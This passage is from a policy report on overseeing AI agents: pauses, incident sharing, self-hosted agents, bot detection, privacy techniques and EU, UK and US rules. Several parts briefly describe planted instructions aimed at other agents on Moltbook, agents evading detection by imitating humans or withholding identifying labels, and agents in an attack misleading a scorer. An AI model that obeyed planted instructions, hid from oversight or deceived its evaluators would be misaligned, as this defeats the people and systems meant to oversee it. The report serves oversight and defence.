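Pauses have side effects. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors who feared being locked in seemed to rush to sell before trading stopped. Agents could rush to act before a pause in the same way, but much faster. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the trigger secret when agents share a limited resource. Stock exchanges publish their triggers, which lets traders plan and makes it easy to check that the exchange has followed its own rules. An operator with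 secret triggers would need an outside auditor to check that it had followed its rules.

The comparison with finance fails in three ways. Investors reach an exchange through registered brokers who know their customers, but anyone can start an agent. An order for shares has a few standard parts, such as the company, quantity and price, whereas an agent's action could be almost anything. And the SEC can order exchanges to build a database and fine firms that fail to report, but no authority has comparable powers over agents in general. Agents that trade on a single marketplace come closest to the financial case, because the marketplace registers its users, sets the format of orders and can suspend accounts.

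### Who could run it

A marketplace or other platform is the easiest place to start. It can see every transaction on its own site without anyone sending it data, and its terms of service can allow it to pause transactions. It can also change the information that agents react to. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market in which agents copy early bets and drown out minority views. The platform could delay showing agents how others have bet. But a platform cannot see the whole pattern when agents spread their orders over several sites, and one that earns commission loses money whenever it pauses sales.

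An industry body could combine data from several platforms, but the companies with the most to hide can refuse to join. Reid and colleagues point out that price collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents take part, while customers bear the cost. They therefore want the rules of a shared environment to require members to hand over monitoring data.

A regulator could compel firms to report, but its powers usually cover one sector in one country. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends several independent bodies with authority to investigate markets of agents and intervene in them. Having several bodies would reduce the risk of relying on a single operator with its own interests, but they would have to agree in advance on who can order a pause.

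On the open web, no platform sits between agents, so nobody is naturally placed to observe patterns across them. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought operators together to plan a halt across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered one. A company that lost a sale because of a mistaken halt might sue.

Whoever runs the system also has to make its penalties hard to evade. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could slightly change a suspended agent and relaunch it under another name. A suspension is harder to evade if it applies to the principal.

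### Why companies may not share data

Competition law is one reason for caution in sharing monitoring data, since sending each seller detailed figures about the others could cause the price coordination that the monitoring was meant to detect. Authorities worry when rivals exchange information about prices, because it helps each of them notice and punish undercutting. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents with equal access to market data raised prices by 22%, but by only 7% when one had less data than the other. Keppo and colleagues connect these findings with the American government's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, because that case also concerned information sharing between rivals.

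Data should therefore flow in one direction, from sellers to the operator, which would send back only a warning or a pause. Even then, a seller might fear that the operator's staff would leak its figures, or that a court would use them against it. Sharing also costs money, and most of the benefit goes to others. A company that reports its agents' orders for controllers helps prevent a shortage for everyone, but it would get the same protection if it left the reporting to others.

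### Sharing incidents instead

Companies could start more simply, by telling each other when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend incident sharing both for environments with common rules and for the open web. Sharing incidents doesn't require a constant stream of data, and a report can leave out prices and customers' names. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to an authority, but a voluntary scheme can include minor ones and pass warnings directly to other companies.

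Sharing information between companies could help detect malicious instructions that spread between agents. A study of Moltbook cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow, including 60 copies of one post from a single source. A company whose agent obeyed such a post might notice only one odd request. If it shared the post's wording, every other company could search its own logs for the same text.

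One alert company can protect many others in this way. Suppose an attack reaches 100 companies and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But the willingness to report matters as much as the ability to detect. If only one in ten of the companies that noticed would report the attack, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 39%.

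Companies hesitate to report an incident because it is embarrassing and may lead to a lawsuit. In 2015, the US Congress partly addressed this problem in cybersecurity by exempting companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes, and by limiting their liability for sharing it. A scheme for reporting agent incidents would probably need similar protection, since a report about two companies' pricing agents could look like competitors exchanging information.

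Incident sharing works for failures that somebody recognises and that happen more than once. It would have been too slow for the rush on pump controllers, which was over in a minute. It would not uncover tacit collusion either, because neither the sellers, who see only good profits, nor their customers, who see only a price, would recognise a failure.

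## Self-hosted agents, privacy and access to records

Most of the monitoring described so far depends on a deployer, which a self-hosted agent doesn't have. Its user runs it on their own or rented hardware, and nobody else has to log or check its actions. Chan and colleagues expected in 2024 that deployers would handle a substantial share of agent activity, because they were convenient to use and only they offered the most capable models. But someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid them. To monitor that person's agents, a government would need help from cloud companies and websites, which would also learn more about their honest customers.

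### Who can see a self-hosted agent

Agents are hardest for outsiders to observe when they run on the user's own hardware with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way after the July attack, and a criminal could do so just as privately.

Many people self-host only part of an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created in November 2025, runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through messaging apps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can work with the user's files, email, calendar and online accounts, and can extend itself by installing add-ons or changing its own code. To use a commercial model, the user gives OpenClaw an access key. The model's provider then receives the agent's requests but may not recognise that they come from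 an agent.

A user can also build an agent from several companies' systems. One company's model might plan a purchase, another's might read web pages, and a third's might write to sellers. Chan and colleagues point out that each system may seem too minor for its supplier to monitor, even if the combination deserves attention.

| Arrangement | Who receives the model's inputs and outputs | Who else could notice the agent |
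|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Only the user | Websites and services it uses |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | The user; the cloud company normally sees only how much computing the account uses | The cloud company; websites and services |
| OpenClaw at home with a commercial model | The user and the model's provider | Websites and services |
| Agent built from several suppliers' systems | The user; each supplier receives only its own part | Websites and services |

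### How many there are

Nobody has a reliable count of self-hosted agents, but security companies have counted OpenClaw installations that are reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, after an increase from about 1,000 in less than a week. Two weeks later, Constantinescu (2026) reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000 (*135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a figure of more than 500,000 for late March.

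| Date in 2026 | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, from its own scan |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as reported by Constantinescu |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | Live checks cited in *ASTELD* |

These figures don't show how fast OpenClaw grew, because the counts may have used different methods. Censys searched for control pages whose titles used two of the assistant's earlier names. Constantinescu describes SecurityScorecard's figure as a sharp jump from other counts reported the same day, and the number of installations probably didn't change that much in a few hours.

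The internet scans behind these counts also miss any agent set up as intended, because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The total in March would have been about five million if one in ten installations were exposed to the internet, or about one million if half were. The scans can't show what share was exposed, or how many of the exposed installations were doing any work.

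Some self-hosted agents are easier to count because they run on rented computers. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reports that five large Chinese cloud companies offered one-click installation within weeks, and that Tencent Cloud passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on its small rented servers. Censys found that at least 30% of the installations it could see were on Alibaba's cloud, though it warns that its method may exaggerate this share. Users control these agents, but the hosting companies could report roughly how many there are.

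### Compute providers as a checkpoint

Chan and colleagues propose two checkpoints for agents without a deployer, the first of which is the compute provider. A provider that noticed a customer running a very large number of agents could ask for proof that the customer had measures such as logging in place. Large deployments could do the most damage, and they are likely to run on rented hardware because cloud computing is usually cheaper.

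A limit on each customer's computing would miss Tencent's OpenClaw users, who together run a very large number of agents but each rent only a small server. Someone with many agents could also stay under the limit by dividing them between several accounts or cloud companies.

The amount of computing a customer uses is also a poor guide to the number of agents when the model runs elsewhere. Suppose a cloud company questioned every customer using more than 100 graphics processors. It would question a hospital group running an open-weight model on 200 of them, but not a fraudster running 5,000 OpenClaw agents on a few ordinary servers and sending the demanding work to a commercial model. Only the model's provider would see the fraudster's heavy use, and it could impose its own conditions.

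When a customer uses a lot of computing, the provider still has to work out whether the customer is running agents or doing something else, such as rendering a film. Asking the customer is less intrusive than inspecting the work, but a dishonest customer can lie, and the provider would find it hard to confirm that the customer's logs were complete.

Most small customers would never hear from the provider, so the direct burden would fall mainly on large ones. The privacy risk is wider. Chan and colleagues warn that providers that watch their customers may be able to infer sensitive information, and that poor security could let attackers steal it. Because a handful of companies dominate the market, as they also note, monitoring all of those companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

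### Service providers as a checkpoint

The second checkpoint is the website or service that the agent tries to use. A bank could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a deployer the bank trusts. This would work wherever the agent ran, including on a home computer. The bank would see only requests to its own site, and the check would not affect agents that never needed a bank.

An agent can get around the refusal by behaving like a human visitor. OpenClaw can read the screen and simulate mouse clicks and typing, according to China Innovation Watch. This is much slower than using an interface built for software, and Chan and colleagues expect many users to prefer the faster route even if it requires an identifier. Users with something to hide would probably still choose the slower one.

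For now, websites can detect many of these agents. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The agents scrolled in jumps and either pasted text or typed with a few milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students typed more slowly and less evenly. A classifier trained on such behaviour made almost no mistakes and detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection service detected only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined the technical details that browsers send with each request and found that agents increasingly resemble people but still leave traces.

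The classifier's test was easier than detecting agents on a real website. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same seven agents, so its score does not show that it would recognise others. A developer could also make an agent type more slowly with an afternoon's work, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people.

This kind of detection also affects human visitors, because a website has to record how everyone types and scrolls to find the agents. If a shop had a million human visits a day and misjudged 0.1% of them, it would turn people away 1,000 times a day. People who use accessibility software might be misjudged more often than most, since their input can look unusual.

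Chan and colleagues suggest that services could instead ask for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, as banks already do when someone opens an account. An agent might still use stolen or forged documents, and the user may have to reveal more than the service needs. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways to let people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

### Signed requests and blocking in 2026

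Websites can increasingly recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised. A new draft of Web Bot Auth, the standard for signing agents' web requests, came out on 1 September 2026. According to the blog guide *web-bot-auth*, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check them.

The current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a particular web address. The signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script could use an agent's signed identity, so the signature does not prove that an AI model is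 involved.

Signing is voluntary, and most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major write that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. The draft therefore gives websites no grounds for refusing unsigned visitors, but leaves the choice to them.

A self-hosted agent can sign its requests too, but this creates a privacy problem. The agent needs a public web address for its key. If only one person uses that address, every website the agent visits can recognise it, and the websites could compare their records. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or role instead of an individual. A service that signs for thousands of users would solve this problem, but those users would depend on an intermediary again.

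Cloudflare has a programme that recognises an agent as a "signed agent" if an end user directs it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The policy condition gives Cloudflare considerable influence over which agents can easily reach the many websites it protects. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an opinion piece, objects that the design makes Cloudflare the arbiter of access. The draft standard does not require Cloudflare to have this role, because any website can check signatures and set its own rules.

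Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, but Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop there. Comet did not send the label that would have let Amazon detect when the agent was active. Amazon sued in November 2025 under laws against unauthorized computer access, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site.

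An appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon directly, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place on 10 September.

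The case continues, and the ruling does not give agents general immunity. A court might rule differently on a company whose agent contacted Amazon from the company's own servers. The ruling concerned a court order against Perplexity, so it does not require Amazon to serve every agent. But Amazon has to recognise Comet before it can block it by technical means, and the ruling makes it harder to use computer-access law against companies whose agents don't identify themselves.

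A platform might want to block agents for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Amazon argued that Perplexity's Comet created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A shop that could admit only agents from approved companies could use that power to protect its sales, whatever the effect on safety.

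### When an agent's records describe a person

The privacy objection applies to all agents, including those with a deployer. Chan and colleagues accept that if agents take over many human activities, information about an agent may be almost the same as information about its user. Suppose someone's assistant books a medical appointment, asks a lawyer about divorce and moves money to a new account. The doctor, the lawyer and the bank would each know one of these facts, but the assistant's log would contain all three. The user's instructions may also reveal plans the user later dropped.

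Deployers make this kind of surveillance easier. To follow a person's ordinary activities, a government would otherwise have to combine records from many places, but one company may hold the full record of that person's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse this power. For example, a state could search for everyone whose agent had helped organise a protest, or a deployer could study what customers were about to buy. Even if neither did so, people might stop using agents for anything they would not want a stranger to read about.

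The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits such records. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a lawful reason to collect this data, should collect no more than its purpose requires, and should not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's log may count as personal data if the agent has access to files that identify people. These are often people other than the user. For example, an agent that sorts a mailbox handles messages from friends, patients or customers who may not know that it exists.

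The GDPR does not prohibit logging, but it conflicts with keeping everything in case it becomes useful. The old transcripts that OpenAI found so useful came from training and testing. A deployer that kept its customers' transcripts for as long would need a much better justification, because those transcripts describe real people.

Businesses worry about secrets as well as personal data. In the pump example, the log would record that the manufacturer was willing to pay $60,000, which any supplier would like to know. Besides no-logging terms, Chan and colleagues list providers' promises not to train models on business customers' data and to let those customers delete records. Some providers let approved customers turn off the filters that check for harmful content. These terms protect business secrets, but they remove evidence that an investigator might need.

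The objection also concerns dependence on a few companies. If banks, shops and other services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have little choice but to use those agents. Rules meant to control powerful companies could then give them more customers and data. Chan and colleagues warn that certified deployers might log far more than necessary, or might not offer an agent that works well in a less common language. A fault at one large deployer would also affect more people.

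### Collecting less and limiting who can read it

One reply is to collect information in proportion to the risk. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and prioritising information about business uses over personal ones. A laboratory supplier could require an identifier and a verified customer, while a railway timetable service would require neither. Most people's daily activities would then produce no extra records.

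The rule would have to apply to actions rather than to whole agents, because the same assistant can both read a timetable and order chemicals. It would still miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps. A government that accepts this limit is choosing to miss some harm in exchange for more privacy.

Another reply is to control who can read existing records. Chan and colleagues distinguish how many records a reader can see from how much detail the reader can see in them. The table shows one way to combine the two for a regulator interested in agents that trade shares.

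| Level of detail | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | How many agents traded yesterday? | Statistics based on all records |
| Records without names | Did many agents react to the same false report? | Only records that match an approved search |
| Records with names | Who ran the agent that placed these orders? | Specific records, on request and with reasons |

Removing names from an agent's logs protects people less than it may seem. Suppose a log shows three facts about a user, each true of one adult in 100 and unrelated to the others. In a city of a million adults, only about one person would match all three. A log could easily contain dozens of such facts, so a regulator should treat logs as sensitive even without names.

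Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator approve access to records that contain names. An investigator who had the identifier of an agent used in a scam would explain to the adjudicator why its records were necessary. If the adjudicator agreed, the deployer would release that agent's records for the relevant period, and nothing about its other customers. Like a search warrant, this procedure takes time, so it suits an investigation better than an attack in progress, and it offers little protection if the adjudicator approves almost every request.

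Some kinds of oversight routinely require users' identities. Chan and colleagues give the example of large-trader reporting in American futures markets, where the regulator uses traders' identities to combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar rule for agents could apply only above a set trading volume, so that small users remain unidentified.

These controls limit outsiders but not the company that holds the records. A data trust, in which users or representatives who answer to them decide how others may use the data, could limit both. The trustees could, for example, allow research on agents' mistakes but refuse to let a deployer use the same logs for advertising. They would need real control over access, since a deployer that kept its own copy could ignore them. They would also need technical advice and money, and it is unclear who would pay.

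Chan and colleagues suggest open-source software for adding identifiers to self-hosted agents, with independent bodies to certify them for free. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. Someone who ran an agent at home could then use a service that required identifiers without relying on an approved deployer or giving one access to everything the agent did.

A fraudster could also get a free certificate, and return with a new one if a bank blocked the first. For large payments, the bank would probably want to know who was responsible. Free certification therefore works best for services where mistakes do little harm, and those services also have the least reason to demand identifiers.

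### Studying use without reading individual records

Regulators often need to know general patterns in how people use agents, and companies can sometimes report these without showing anyone individual records. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few users. Analysts see descriptions of the remaining groups, such as "planning a trip", but not the conversations.

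Anthropic later used similar methods to study agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). For agents that customers had built on its models, it analysed individual tool calls and did not try to reconstruct whole agents. This gives a broad picture of what agents do, including some self-hosted ones that rely on Anthropic's models, but is less useful for counting the sub-agents that worked on a task.

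Clio's protection depends on the model leaving out private details and on the minimum group size. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record, usually by adding random noise. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. With an epsilon of 0.5, adding or removing one agent can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65.

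Suppose a deployer wants to publish how many of its agents made payments yesterday. One agent can change the count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution that is symmetrical around zero and has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The noise changes the count by no more than 6 about 95% of the time.

| True number of agents | Published number, 95% of the time | Possible error |
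|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 11,994 to 12,006 | 0.05% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 200% |
| 0 | −6 to 6 | – |

The noise makes no practical difference to the count of 12,000, but a published count of 2 could easily come from a true count of three or zero. This protects a small company whose three agents are the only ones in some category. The protection is incomplete, because an observer who knew the true number was either zero or three, and thought both equally likely, could guess correctly about 76% of the time.

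Publishing the count repeatedly weakens the protection. If the company's three agents made payments every day and the deployer published a new noisy count each day for a month, an observer could average the counts and be almost certain that the agents existed. To keep a total epsilon of 0.5 across 30 counts, the deployer could make the noise 30 times larger. The error would then usually stay within about 180 (1.5% of 12,000).

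The deployer also has to decide whether to protect agents or people. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had about 88 agents for every person researchers could identify. If one person may run up to 88 agents, hiding whether that person is in the data takes 88 times as much noise as hiding one agent. The error would usually stay within about 530, or 4.4% of 12,000, which is accurate enough for a regulator following a trend.

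The same noise would hide three agents committing fraud. Private counts can show a government that agents are moving into banking, but an investigator still needs the records of particular agents.

### Which protections are in use

Companies have adopted the protections they can introduce on their own, but there has been less progress on protections that need an independent institution. The judgements in the table apply only to agents.

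| Protection | State of use |
|---|---|
| Collecting less | In use through contracts that promise no logging, though not clearly in proportion to risk |
| Limiting the detail that analysts see | In use at Anthropic |
| Noisy counts | Established in other fields, including the 2020 US census; a proposal for agents |
| Outside approval for records with names | Courts can already order disclosure in some cases; a dedicated adjudicator is a proposal |
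| Data trusts | A proposal |
| Free certification | Established for websites; a proposal for agents, which have no widely trusted issuer |

Chan and colleagues offered the last three as ideas to explore and described no working example for agents. The protections in use have reduced how much people can read, but they mostly let the company holding the data decide what to collect and whom to tell. A large business can negotiate for better terms, but someone using a personal assistant usually has to accept the standard ones, even though the assistant may handle much more information about their private life.

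## What laws, regulators and standards require

The law can take some decisions about agents' records away from the companies that hold them. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, monitoring and incident reports, but its duties for high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for others. Its articles on logging do not mention sub-agents. British regulators rely mainly on duties that predate agents. Much of what governments and standards bodies have written specifically about agents is non-binding advice.

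### Which agents the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, access to essential services, policing and border control. The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The duties start earlier for the first group, on a date that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed by 16 months.

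Buying pumps is not on the list, so the purchasing agent, its three sub-agents and the freight agent would probably fall outside the logging duties, however much money they spent. A recruitment agent would normally be covered. Suppose a retailer uses one that a software firm runs. The agent starts a sub-agent to read applications and another to rank them, and it uses a background-checking company's agent.

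The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The software firm would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer, although people who write about agents often call the firm that runs an agent its deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person running an assistant at home has no deployer's duties.

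### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result.

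For everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. A log containing only "application 512 rejected" and a time would probably have too little detail to help anyone identify a risk. But the article does not make clear whether the software firm must record which sub-agent ranked the application or what instructions that sub-agent received.

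Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control and allow other laws, especially on data protection, to change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

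Six months would have been long enough for the known incidents of 2026, where the longest delay before disclosure or confirmation was about five months. It is short for a biased hiring agent, whose effects may take years to become visible. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose but gives no longer figure, so the retailer could not safely assume that six months was enough.

National authorities can ask to see the logs, but the articles on logging give rejected applicants no right to read them. The retailer does have to tell applicants that it uses such a system, and some people can ask for an explanation of a decision.

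Companies also need to be able to find the right files among those they keep. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Oversight, monitoring and incident reports

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

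Article 14's requirement for a safe halt can plausibly be read to cover sub-agents, though the article does not say so explicitly. If the retailer stopped the recruitment agent but the ranking agent went on rejecting people, the software firm could hardly claim that the system had halted. To stop every sub-agent, the firm would in practice need either a current list of them or a platform that could stop them all at once. On this reading, Article 14 gives stronger support for recording sub-agents than the logging article does.

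Article 72 also requires the software firm to monitor how the system performs after sale. The firm must collect and analyse data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and set out in advance how it will do so. "Where relevant", the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which the Act's explanatory Recital 155 extends to other devices and software. This provision comes closest to covering failures that arise between agents. However, Article 72 gives the software firm no power to demand records from the background-checking company, which may be the only party able to explain what went wrong.

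If the retailer, as a deployer, has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Financial institutions meet the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has to report one to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely link with its system, and within these limits:

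| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| Death | Ten days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

Reporting deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A company that took three months to notice that its agent had broken discrimination law could still report on time. On their own, the deadlines give companies little reason to detect incidents early and even favour those that do not look, so the separate duty to monitor has to provide that reason.

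A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This matters for agents because a firm can change a prompt or replace a model in minutes and then be unable to reproduce the failure.

The Act required guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission says it published a draft on 26 September 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus changed the dates.

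Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a different duty. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. This duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model for recruitment or policing, so it is more relevant to a laboratory whose agents escape from a test. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

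### How sub-agents fit the Act's categories

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary for businesses, the drafts treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same rule applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Without this rule, a software firm could divide recruitment among several agents and claim that none of them made the decision.

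Having an employee approve each rejection would not exempt the retailer from the rules either, because under the drafts human involvement does not change a system's classification. The compliance company Enzai notes that the drafts are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

This approach works well for sub-agents that the recruitment agent starts inside the software firm's own product. The reading agent and the ranking agent belong to one high-risk system, and the firm is the provider of that whole system. The firm still has some freedom over how it logs the handoffs between them.

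The Act is harder to apply when an agent builds something new. Suppose the recruitment agent trains a model on the retailer's past hiring decisions and uses it to rank applicants. The new model could easily qualify as a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan when it first assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Someone who makes such a change can take on all of a provider's duties, but only a person, company or public body can be a provider under the Act, so the agent cannot. The software firm gave the agent the ability to train models and the retailer set it to work, and the Act's definitions do not settle which of them made the change.

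The log would have to show a possible substantial modification no matter who made it, because Article 12 requires records that help people identify such modifications. A log that omitted the training of a new model would not meet this requirement. The article is therefore a reasonable legal basis for recording unplanned sub-agents, but a weaker one for recording routine sub-agents, which the provider planned for from the start.

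The outside agent is the most difficult case. If its background checks influence who gets the job, the drafts suggest that it is part of the same high-risk system. But its records belong to another company, so neither the software firm nor the retailer has to keep them. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A firm could use such an agreement to obtain the background-checking company's logs. If an agent found a background checker on the web halfway through a task, there would be no such agreement, and the agent's provider would have to prevent this or accept a gap in its compliance.

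A company can also become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs or manage staff performance. If the retailer's personnel department built the recruitment agent from a general-purpose assistant, the retailer would have to assess the whole system, document it and register it in an EU database before using it. A department that can build an agent in an afternoon may not know that these duties apply.

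### British regulators and existing duties

Britain has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to the use of AI by banks, insurers and investment firms. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, with 20 short case studies. Law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new requirements. Firms remain responsible for deciding what is proportionate.

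The examples are still useful evidence of what a supervisor will look for. Good practice includes ongoing monitoring, trained oversight staff and a clear route for raising problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, so nobody knew where to report risks when they emerged. Other firms had no structured process for testing and approving AI uses, which left gaps in their documentation and made their systems harder to audit.

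The rules are clearer about who is responsible for an AI system than about what records to keep. The firm and its senior managers are responsible whether they built the system or bought it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time. A bank that did not know its agent had started sub-agents would struggle to show any of this, even though no rule requires it to list them.

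The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent it does not run, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Identifiers and delegation credentials are meant to provide this information.

Reporting may be the first area where advice becomes a duty. In a speech on the day the examples came out, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) quotes her view that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority". In a near-miss, a payment limit might block an agent's attempt to send £50,000 to the wrong account. No customer would complain, so the bank could report the attempt only if its own systems had recorded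 it and someone had noticed. Reporting near-misses therefore depends on monitoring much more than reporting losses does.

The FCA also plans a framework for agents in finance that would cover identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes this as joint work with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories. The framework could eventually cover delegation to sub-agents.

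Regulators outside finance take a similar position. On 30 October the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications said in a joint statement on personal agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. In its guidance on customer-facing agents, updated the same day, the competition regulator advises businesses to keep regular human oversight and reminds them that using an outside supplier does not transfer responsibility.

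### American laws and voluntary promises

The American state laws closest to this subject apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to the businesses that run agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

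The definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure people or come close to catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries. Whether a similar attack would count could depend on whether lawyers saw the agents' attempts to mislead a scorer as deception of the developer.

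From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like the European deadlines, this shorter one begins only once the developer knows enough to recognise an incident. Neither state's reporting rule requires a business to list the sub-agents that its purchasing or recruitment agent starts.

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to having internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The auditor could check whether a company monitors its agents as it claims, but a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

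Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests why this might help. Wijk and colleagues had six days, began after the damage was done, and could not examine how OpenAI had responded. Evaluators already inside the company could ask about a strange message board in the week it appeared.

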